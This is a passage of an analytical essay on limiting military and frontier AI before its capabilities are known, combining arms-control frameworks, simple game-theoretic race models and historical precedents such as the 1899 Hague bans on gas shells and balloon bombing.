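# Limiting military and frontier AI before its capabilities are known: incentives, precedents and consultation with industry

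## What does it mean to limit a technology before it matures?

Arms control mostly deals with weapons that armies already own, but governments now face requests to give up or restrict military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that engineers are still working out. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, gave themselves two years to write an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

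A government in those talks might have engineers developing a small armed drone that chooses its own targets. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), explains how autonomous weapons differ from ordinary armed drones. An ordinary drone may fly itself to the area, but a human operator watches the camera feed, picks the target and orders the shot. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks a target without further human action. Whoever launched it may know what kind of target it is looking for, but not whom it will hit or when. The government's drone could prove useless if cheap decoys fool it or commanders never trust it. It could also prove decisive, because jamming the radio link stops a piloted drone but may not stop an autonomous one. Seven states, including Austria and Brazil, proposed a protocol that would ban some classes of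 autonomous weapon and restrict others. The government has to respond to that proposal before it knows whether its drone will be useless or decisive.

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines arms control as agreements among states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. These agreements need not be treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union held back on anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement, and the article finds that legal status has little effect on whether restraint succeeds. The article came out of work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

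A limit can apply at any of the five stages in that definition. The Treaty of Pelindaba begins at research: its parties undertake "not to conduct research on" any nuclear explosive device (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty*, 1996). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 begins at development. Its parties promised never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the agents it covers (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The 1997 ban on anti-personnel land mines applies to production. It stops its members from making and stocking the mines but leaves them the underlying technology. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 concerns fielding. Its parties may own nuclear weapons but agreed not to "emplant or emplace" them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone (NTI, *Seabed Treaty*). The 1995 protocol on blinding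 lasers governs use, prohibiting armies from employing lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

The stage at which a limit applies is different from the maturity of the technology when states agree to it, though the two are easily confused. The Treaty of Pelindaba covers even research, yet African states signed it in 1996, half a century after Hiroshima, when everybody knew what nuclear weapons did. The laser protocol governs battlefield use, but states adopted it before armies had come to rely on the weapon. The difficulties below come from immaturity, whatever stage the rule applies to.

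### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave what is now the usual statement of the timing problem, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the slowness to people and institutions adjusting their behaviour around the technology. The technology also attracts groups with an interest in its continuation, which obstruct control.

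Weapons have been hard to limit both before and after they mature. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas, but only when it was delivered by projectiles. The drafters wrote a rule for the gas weapon they could picture, and it did not cover the canisters Germany used in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the longer study behind Lamberth and Scharre's article, observes that once a weapon has entered the arsenal, the state depends on it for security, and it may have acquired advocates inside the bureaucracy.

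Early ignorance is worse for weapons than in Collingridge's sentence, which is about unknown harms. A defence ministry does not know the benefits either, and it may misjudge the harms until a weapon is first used in war. According to CNAS, that is when people fully grasped the horror of poison gas and nuclear weapons.

The article *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge criticised the dilemma himself and developed ideas for keeping a technology controllable. Genus and Stirling list several: keeping a range of technical options open, preferring choices that people can later correct, managing entrenchment as it builds, and making performance less sensitive to error. They add that, to avoid a big mistake, a decision-maker may need knowledge about a class of similar decisions rather than about the particular technology, and that the first can exist while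 the second is still missing. If so, the history of chemical, biological and laser weapons is useful to someone deciding about AI, even though none of those technologies resembles it much.

Anticipatory arms control, which some writers call preventive arms control, is the attempt to limit a technology early, despite uncertainty about what to forbid. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, define it as seeking restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already militarised or difficult to restrict. They argue mainly that restraint becomes considerably harder once a company has released a model or nuclear planners have adopted it. That seems right, but it is a reason to act early and doesn't settle what to forbid. After an April 2026 conference that brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities and the AI industry, the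 organisers released seven principles. One calls for keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. Another holds that AI must protect human survival, which few would oppose, but an engineer could not use it to decide what not to build.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre judge a proposed limit's chance of success by whether states want it (desirability) and whether they could make it work (feasibility). They expect success to become more likely as both rise.

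Lamberth and Scharre judge the desirability of arms control by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". Military value covers how effective the weapon is, whether it provides a unique capability, and whether it can decide a battle. Perceived horribleness covers needless suffering, failure to distinguish civilians from combatants, and danger to strategic or political stability. Their main example is that states have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They attribute this to the greater military value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

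The argument risks being circular if the evidence that gas had little value is that states renounced it. The CNAS report partly avoids this by showing that gas does have some value, since the mere threat of it forces enemy troops into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. On this account, states gave up a useful weapon because the suffering it caused and the fear of retaliation in kind outweighed its usefulness. The framework as a whole relies heavily on fear of retaliation. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas, they declared that it would stop binding them if others broke it.

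Feasibility has four parts:

- Clarity. States must be able to tell what the rule forbids. "No gas" is clear. A rule from 1907 against bombing "undefended" cities was much less so, and complete bans have in general held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances.
- Ability to comply. Germany and Britain began the Second World War with some mutual restraint about bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.
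- Verification, meaning some way to check whether the others comply. Inspectors are one way. For the missile treaties of the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence, including satellites.
- The number of states whose agreement the limit needs. Two superpowers could settle complicated rules between them. A weapon that many countries can build needs many signatures.

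CNAS built this framework on earlier lists by two legal scholars, Sean Watts (six criteria) and Rebecca Crootof (eight), who broadly agree that a weapon's effectiveness matters most. Because the framework doesn't weight its factors, it can't be used to judge how horrific a weapon must be to outweigh its usefulness, and it works better as a checklist than as a forecast.

The more serious problem with limiting an immature technology is that states don't yet know its military value. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states may then err on the side of keeping the technology as an option, a tendency that political scientists have modelled formally. Talk of AI as "game-changing" reinforces this tendency. Lamberth and Scharre suspect that much of this rhetoric exceeds what armies are actually investing, but states act on the value they perceive, even if they are mistaken. Immaturity does make limits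 easier in one respect, because a state that has not yet built its defences around a weapon gives up less by renouncing it.

### Why AI fits badly

AI is difficult to limit under nearly every heading of the framework. It is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a submarine. A pledge of "no AI" would therefore be less clear than one of "no gas", since people disagree about what counts as AI. The CNAS report compares such a pledge to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". Much military AI will be used outside weapons, for tasks such as predicting when an engine needs repair or sorting images. The technology's breadth also increases the number of states involved, because so many can obtain it.

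The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology defeats a ban on military AI as a whole, but it has little force against narrower limits. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers wrote rules for aircraft, submarines, gas and exploding bullets, all of them applications of engines or chemistry, which were also general-purpose technologies. Several of these rules failed, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to how the weapons worked in war. States had no trouble defining a submarine. A limit on a particular application of AI is therefore at least conceivable.

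Companies build most of the technology but do not sign treaties. Shaw and colleagues say the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, and that the market rewards speed. A government that accepts a limit may therefore be promising restraint on behalf of firms whose work it does not fully understand.

Limits on military software are hard to verify. A "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one, and an inspector who sees a vehicle's sensors learns little about the algorithm behind them. Even if a state lets inspectors read the code, it can install different code after they leave, far faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would monitor military software continuously and report any change, but they note that a routine update on the eve of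 a conflict could look to the other side like a breach.

One proposal is to limit what outsiders can see rather than software. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones, for example, could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. But the broader rule would also cover piloted drones, whose value armies already know. It would be easier to verify but less desirable, and there may be no version that is good on both counts.

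### Three things a limit could cover

"Limits on AI" can mean at least three different things, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

Autonomous weapons are the most familiar. A UN expert group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target, so the drone described earlier would qualify. The draft prohibits using such weapons only where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. It also says states should not make or stockpile systems that they could never use lawfully. A government could keep developing its drone under these rules but would have to find out whether the drone meets them. The limit applies to physical weapons, mostly to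 their use, and many states would have to accept it.

AI in nuclear command means software that helps to detect an attack, advise leaders or carry out a launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. It helps that few states own such weapons, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there might be more room for agreement here than elsewhere in AI. But verification is extremely difficult, because a rival cannot observe the software inside a command post. The principle is also loosely worded. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United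 States and China cannot use the same language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. And the principle doesn't cover every way AI could affect the nuclear balance. The arms control specialists on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discuss future systems that might make the oceans transparent and so expose missile submarines. Such a system might never work, but if it did, it could threaten a country's deterrent without playing any part in a launch order.

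Limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is different because these models are not weapons. Companies train them for civilian customers, but abilities useful for cyberattacks or for work on biological weapons can come with the general competence. A limit would therefore apply at research and development, before anyone has chosen a military use. The one physical means of enforcement is that training takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which states can track or withhold. This becomes less effective once training ends, because running a finished model generally takes much less computing power than training it. Finished models can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did onto a public message board in 2023 despite the company's attempt to restrict access. Uncertainty is also greatest here, because a frontier model has no set purpose, while a government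 at least knows what the drone is for.

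## Why would a state refuse to limit a weapon whose value it does not yet know?

In a hypothetical example, two rival governments are deciding whether to develop the drone described earlier, without knowing whether it will work. It has a 0.2 probability of proving decisive, in which case the side that builds it first gains 50 and the other loses 50, in whatever units their defence ministries use to compare outcomes. Otherwise neither side gains anything. Development costs each side 3 whatever happens, and a ban that both sides keep is worth 0 to each.

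If both go ahead, a government that gives itself probability p of winning expects:

0.2 × [50p − 50(1 − p)] − 3 = 20p − 13

At even odds p is 0.5, and refusing the ban is worth −3, because the possible gain and loss cancel out and only the development cost remains. Both governments therefore prefer the ban, and they would still prefer it if the weapon had a 0.9 probability of proving decisive. So on these numbers, not knowing the weapon's value gives neither government a reason to refuse. This result depends on one side's gain being exactly the other side's loss. If the research also had civilian uses, or protected both countries against a third, a ban would deprive them of those benefits even at even odds.

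Neither government will stop on its own, though. One that holds back while its rival goes ahead saves 3 but has a 0.2 chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 10. One that goes ahead while its rival holds back expects to gain 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race between states in the same way. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone to make its systems safer becomes less secure. States can escape such a dilemma with an agreement that both can enforce, so it is puzzling that they rarely make one.

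### Keeping the option open

Lamberth and Scharre observe that states keep uncertain technologies available. A simple reason is that a state can usually stop partway. Suppose the first of the 3 units pays for research that shows whether the drone will be decisive, and a government pays the other 2 only if it will be. With even odds of winning, refusal now costs 1.4 units on average instead of 3. The ban is still better, but by less. A government that must commit all 3 units at the start refuses the ban if it puts its chance of winning above 0.65, while one that can stop partway refuses above 0.57.

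A hesitant government should find a ban on fielding a weapon easier to sign than a ban on research, because only the research ban removes the option of fielding the weapon later. But under a fielding ban its rival keeps that option too, and a rival that has finished its research could field the weapon soon after breaking the agreement.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) doubt that uncertainty explains much. They argue that states can write flexible agreements, and that states have also failed to control some weapons that everybody understood well. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, has such flexibility. It allows either party to ask a joint commission to consider "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" that the text does not cover (Péczeli, *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The second argument seems weaker.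 The failure to control well-understood weapons shows that there are other obstacles, but uncertainty may still be one of them.

### Two sides that both expect to win

Now suppose each government believes it would win with probability 0.7. Each expects 20 × 0.7 − 13 = +1 and refuses the ban. Together they still lose 6, because one side's gain is the other's loss and both have paid for development. They can't both be right, since their probabilities of winning add up to 1.4. Neither could pay the other to sign, because each would want at least 1 for signing and expects to be worse off under the ban even before paying anything.

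The more likely a weapon is to be decisive, the less overconfident a government has to be to refuse a limit. If the probability of a decisive weapon is 0.5 instead of 0.2, a government refuses once it puts its own chance above 0.56. Talk of "game-changing" AI could therefore make a ban harder to reach, even if both sides believed it equally and neither thought itself far ahead.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that belief in one's own superiority cannot by itself prevent a deal. A state that expects to come out ahead still has reason to offer its rival a settlement that reflects the expected result, because that would save both of them the expense of getting there. This works if the two agree about who is superior, but not if each thinks it is. Their model leaves out the second case because it assumes that both states know everything except whether one of them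 is secretly arming.

Evidence often fails to correct such beliefs before states have spent much, and *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) offers secrecy as a reason. States keep a new technology secret to stop it from spreading to others, but secrecy also prevents them from judging who is ahead. By the time the first mover learns that others are close behind, the technology is usually already emerging or deployed, and the first mover is caught in a competition it cannot win. Canfil supports the argument with two little-known historical cases and data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

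In the example, suppose the two governments discover that they are evenly matched only after each has spent its 3 units. From then on, the race is worth 0 to each, since the odds are even and the money is already spent. The ban is also worth 0, because it can no longer save each government the 3 units it would have saved a month earlier. A cautious government might still want to avoid the gamble, but the slightest optimism or fear of being cheated is enough to make it carry on.

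Internal politics can also distort a state's estimate of a weapon's value. In an earlier version of Canfil's theory, presented in a seminar by Harvard's Belfer Center, leaders who know little about a technology depend on advisers from competing factions, each with its own bureaucratic incentives. In this account, an early ban is a hedge that appeals to leaders who are pessimistic about the future security environment.

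A state that doubts it can win an arms race will still build if no ban is on offer. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States actually had 40 and the Soviet Union 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount the episode as a case of secrecy making a race worse. In the example, too, a government that rates its chance of winning at only 0.3 still races, because it expects to lose 7 by racing and 10 by standing still.

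### Fear of cheating, and what inspectors learn

A government may also doubt that its rival would keep the ban. If each side again has an even chance of winning an open race, the rival might break the agreement undetected with probability q. The government would then have a 0.2 chance of losing 50 whenever the rival cheats, so the ban is worth −10q. It expects −3 from an open race, so it prefers the ban only if q is below 0.3. A more optimistic government tolerates less risk of cheating. If it puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, it would still accept a reliable ban, but it would accept an unreliable one only if q is below 0.1.

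States are tempted to cheat because undetected cheating is worth +7. Some American writers assume the other side will do so. According to an essay from NIPP, a US policy institute, China favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to gain an advantage by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman consider the temptation to cheat the obvious explanation for the rarity of arms control, but an insufficient one, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. In their model, one state may arm secretly, and the other may respond by attacking it or by arming too. If monitoring has no side effects, the two always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave a cheater no better off than if there had never been an agreement, because the other side would see it arming at once and respond as quickly as it would have without one. Until then,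 both save the expense of arming, so both should sign.

But monitoring does have side effects. Inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons also learn how one might attack the base. Coe and Vaynman therefore impose two conditions on any deal:

- The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. Cheating must be likely enough to come to light that it isn't worth trying. The minimum is higher if a state could arm quickly, if the new weapon would greatly shift the balance of power, or if it looks like civilian equipment.
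- The security requirement sets a maximum. Monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

If the minimum level of inspection required is higher than the maximum acceptable, the two sides cannot reach a deal even though both would like one.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to try to overthrow him. As a result, inspections never reassured other governments that the programmes had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air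 forces because they would have shown how weak its own forces were. France would not accept limits without inspections because it wanted to be certain that Germany remained militarily inferior. The powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings, the third of which is the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure measures the size of the races in which the trade-off came up, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

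A state with an unproven weapon also has to hide whether the idea works at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that merely showing that a technology is possible can bring more competitors into a race, and an inspector's visit might have the same effect. In the example, if inspections would reduce q to 0.1, the ban is worth −1, which is 2 better than an open race. If the government thinks the visits would give away secrets worth more than 2, it will refuse.

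### Which technologies make inspection costly

Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to turn the trade-off into a prediction. The first is how easy it is to distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. This depends on physical appearance, whether the two versions share a production line, how armies deploy theirs, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. The second is how integrated the technology is, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see. They applied these two measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and counted some more than once because their position changed over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

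| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits without on-site inspection | Warships in 1922 and 1930: naval powers agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence to check them |
| **Military version hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states accepted inspectors in civilian plants under the treaty of 1968 | Anti-satellite weapons: three rounds of superpower talks failed |

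Missiles illustrate the first variable. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launching facilities as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both space and military sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged, as space launchers had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads, while armies were putting their missiles in hardened silos. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides reached an agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Better spy satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised the differences between the rockets.

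A plant that enriches nuclear fuel for a power station can also produce material for a bomb, so outsiders can't tell what a country is doing without going inside. Governments let inspectors in because inspectors learn little there about the rest of the country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

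Anti-satellite weapons combined both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle to be included in the ban, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. By then satellites were also guiding conventional forces and serving commercial customers. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that what inspectors learned could create "an unacceptable risk".

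These cases show that a technology can become easier or harder to limit as it matures. Missiles became easier to limit because the military version came to look different from the civilian one. Satellites became harder to limit because their military and civilian versions converged and their uses multiplied. A government that postpones a decision about an immature technology cannot know whether it will become easier or harder to limit.

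Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call the "dead zone", the worst combination for reaching agreement, because its software is opaque and it has many uses. They think this will obstruct agreement even after AI's applications become less uncertain, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities.

That may well be right about AI weapons, but the evidence is thinner for AI as a whole. The dataset covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out technologies that only improve other equipment, such as electricity, and AI in general seems to belong with those. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe say that semiconductors and high-performance computers would also count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They excluded these technologies partly because states gain so little from mutual restraint over them that the absence of treaties is not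 evidence about inspection. The dataset also has only five cases in the dead zone. One of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because it had major verification problems, so it is unclear what outcome they would have counted against the theory.

### When one side knows that it is ahead

If the winner is known in advance, however, that government expects 20 − 13 = +7 from refusing a ban, so it refuses. Its rival expects to lose 10 even if it spends nothing on development, so it would welcome a ban. Proposals to limit a weapon therefore tend to come from states that are behind, and the state that is ahead has some reason to distrust such proposals.

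A leading state may still want arms control if it can choose the terms. Great powers have often used agreements to codify their advantages, according to Péczeli, who thinks it more useful to treat arms control as a form of competition than as an alternative to it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the three purposes governments pursue in such talks, and traces all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Péczeli also uses missile defence as an example of a current deadlock. Vladimir Putin has demanded legally binding limits on defensive systems before any further nuclear reductions, and Péczeli considers it unlikely that the United States would accept a cap on its interceptors. Using arms control to preserve an advantage is harder when a technology is immature, because the leading state doesn't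 yet know which rule would protect its lead.

In the example, the leader gives up 7 by accepting a ban and the rival avoids a loss of 10, so both would be better off if the rival gave the leader compensation worth between 7 and 10. No compensation could help if both sides expected to win. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a trade in the other direction, in which the leader shares other discoveries with the state that is behind in exchange for its promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, the trade works only for some sizes of gap between the two states, and rivals that are too close cannot avoid the race.

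The leader might instead promise not to abuse its victory. If the rival believed the promise, it would expect to lose less than 50 and would have less reason to race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to acquire a decisive advantage and tries to signal that it would respect its rival's sovereignty. But only the leader knows whether it would, and a leader that intended to dominate its rival would have every reason to make the same promise.

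Canfil argues that a leading state should want an early ban if it suspects its lead won't last. Suppose a government would certainly win if the race ended today, but expects its rival to draw level before the drone is ready. Refusing a ban is then worth −3 to it rather than +7, so it should propose one while it can still ask for something in return. Canfil thinks such foresight is unusual.

### The veil of uncertainty

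There is an argument that states should find it easier to agree on limits when they don't know a weapon's value. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. Negotiators usually face a trade-off between the benefits both sides would share and each side's wish for the best possible terms, an idea that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to the strategist Thomas Schelling. States that can't tell who will win a technological race can't tell which terms would favour them. Behind this "veil of uncertainty", they have less to bargain over and might accept a rule that is fair to both.

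The example partly supports the argument, since both governments want the ban at even odds, but a government that knows it will win no longer does. Formal work on AI also provides some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its model doesn't include uncertainty about which state is ahead, but the paper cites earlier research in which more uncertainty of this kind made a moratorium stable under a wider range of conditions.

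The weakness is that the veil works only if states recognise that they don't know who would win. The two governments that each gave themselves a 0.7 chance of winning didn't know either, yet each concluded from the same lack of evidence that it was the likely winner. Officials tend to do this when they have a programme to defend.

A ban agreed while neither side knows who would win also has to last once they find out. If one government learns a year later that it would certainly have won, keeping the ban leaves it worse off by 7, and it will look for a way out. Verification makes such a discovery more likely, because inspectors who visit laboratories to check compliance will also learn which side has the better ones. The two sides therefore need enough information to trust the agreement, but little enough that both still want it. Reporting on each other's stocks of finished weapons might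 reveal little about who would win, but reporting on research would probably reveal a good deal.

Uncertainty about a government's politics can also help arms control. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman finds that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. It doesn't follow that uncertainty about a weapon has the same effect.

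### What race models find about information

Several formal models relate the danger of a race to what the competitors know. The ones below don't include a choice to accept or refuse a ban, but they are relevant to what happens when states refuse one, and to whether states should want to know more about each other's progress before they decide.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1,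 a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds the same amount of risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when capability matters less relative to cutting safety.

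Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

- 0 if neither team knows any capability
- 33 percent if each knows only its own
- 42 percent if each knows both

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low, and a low-capability team wins only if its rival is weaker still. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than a low-capability team winning. Private information is therefore safer than public information, although this can reverse when enmity is low and talent counts for little. In every case, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition in 2013, because organisations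 knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. That is difficult to believe now that companies publish test results for each new model.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race between two states. Their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead in performance turns into victory. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when m is 1, and about 99 percent when m is 10. States have little reason to sacrifice safety when the result is mostly luck, so risk generally rises with m. Again, it is never more dangerous for states to know no one's capability, including their own, than for each to know only its own. Whether it is safer for them to know each other's capability as well depends on m. If a small lead is nearly sure to win, this knowledge increases the danger, because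 states that discover they are close will drop their precautions. If luck matters more, it reduces the danger, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

The early history of the atomic bomb fits the result about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and its spending on the project reached 0.4 percent of national output by 1944. It then went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer this and their other cases as illustrations, and the war itself would explain much of the change. Still, it suggests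 that rivals are least inclined to race for a weapon while nobody knows whether it will work.

Adding a shared disaster to the worked example strengthens the case for a ban. If racing carries a 5 percent chance of an accident that means a loss of 100 for each side, refusal is worth 5 less to both, and a government refuses only if it puts its chance of winning above 0.9. Nobody knows the real risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories rather than states. In its model, racing makes a catastrophe 69 percentage points more likely than coordination does if development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and 21 points more likely if it carries a 25 percent risk. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. Two governments that agree about who is ahead could still disagree about a ban because one of them thinks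 the danger is smaller.

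## When have states accepted limits in advance, and did the limits hold?

In August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Mouravieff, invited the other powers to a conference on armaments. He complained that states were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that a new discovery could make worthless the next day. The programme he sent out the following January would have forbidden new firearms of every kind, new explosives, stronger gunpowder, submarines, and the dropping of explosives from balloons (Scott, 1915, *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*).

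Delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague in May 1899 and rejected most of the proposed limits on weapons. They disagreed about what counted as a "new" gun. Captain Scheine of Russia said it meant an entirely new type and not an improved one, but the French admiral Pephau replied that a new type was only an old one gradually modified, as *The Two Hague Conferences* recounts. A bigger obstacle was that the great powers wanted better guns. A ban on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted, won nine votes to six, with six abstentions. But Holls (1900), in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, notes that Russia was the only great power willing to accept such restrictions, and the conference left the matter for governments to study. When Russia proposed to freeze field guns at the best existing model, nobody voted in favour, and Russia abstained. A proposed ban on submarines also failed,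 because France and several small states wanted them to defend their coasts.

Three bans survived. One covered expanding bullets, which British India was already manufacturing. The other two covered gas shells and bombs dropped from balloons, and nobody had yet made either weapon work.

### The gas declaration and Mahan's vote

When Scheine saw that his proposal against new explosives would fail, he offered instead to ban shells that spread poisonous gas. Count Soltyk of Austria-Hungary objected that all explosives give off some harmful gas, so Scheine limited the ban to shells made solely to spread it. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* therefore covers only "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It bound its members only in wars among themselves, and stopped binding them once a state outside the agreement joined the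 fighting.

Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate and a well-known historian of sea power, cast the subcommittee's only vote against the ban on gas shells. In the reasons he put on record, which Holls reproduces, Mahan argued that no such shell was yet in practical use, so the delegates could not know whether it would decide battles or merely injure people more than necessary. He thought they should vote once somebody had produced a shell that worked. He added that critics had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous, yet armed forces now used both without scruple. He also thought it illogical to worry about choking men with gas when everyone accepted blowing open an ironclad at midnight and leaving four or five hundred sailors to drown.

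Mahan's government shared his doubts. In his instructions to the delegation, the secretary of state questioned whether it was wise to restrain American inventors, and whether states would resist the temptation to break such a promise in wartime. Andrew White, who led the delegation, was unhappy with the vote. He wrote in his diary that torpedoes struck only military and naval forces, whereas gas bombs could kill women and children in towns. But he felt a layman could do little against "the foremost contemporary military and naval experts".

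The committee's Dutch president, van Karnebeek, asked Mahan to make the vote unanimous, because six states had made their support conditional on unanimity. Mahan refused on principle, and Britain then also voted no. The other 24 delegations signed. Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, which left the United States as the only opponent.

Mahan was right that nobody knew what gas would do. But his plan to wait for a working shell failed because no conference met between the shell's invention and the first war in which armies wanted to use it.

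### An expiry date for the balloon ban

Captain William Crozier, the American army delegate, faced the same uncertainty as Mahan but reached a different conclusion. A subcommittee had voted almost unanimously, with Crozier in the majority, to ban bombing from balloons permanently. A week later he asked for the ban to last five years instead.

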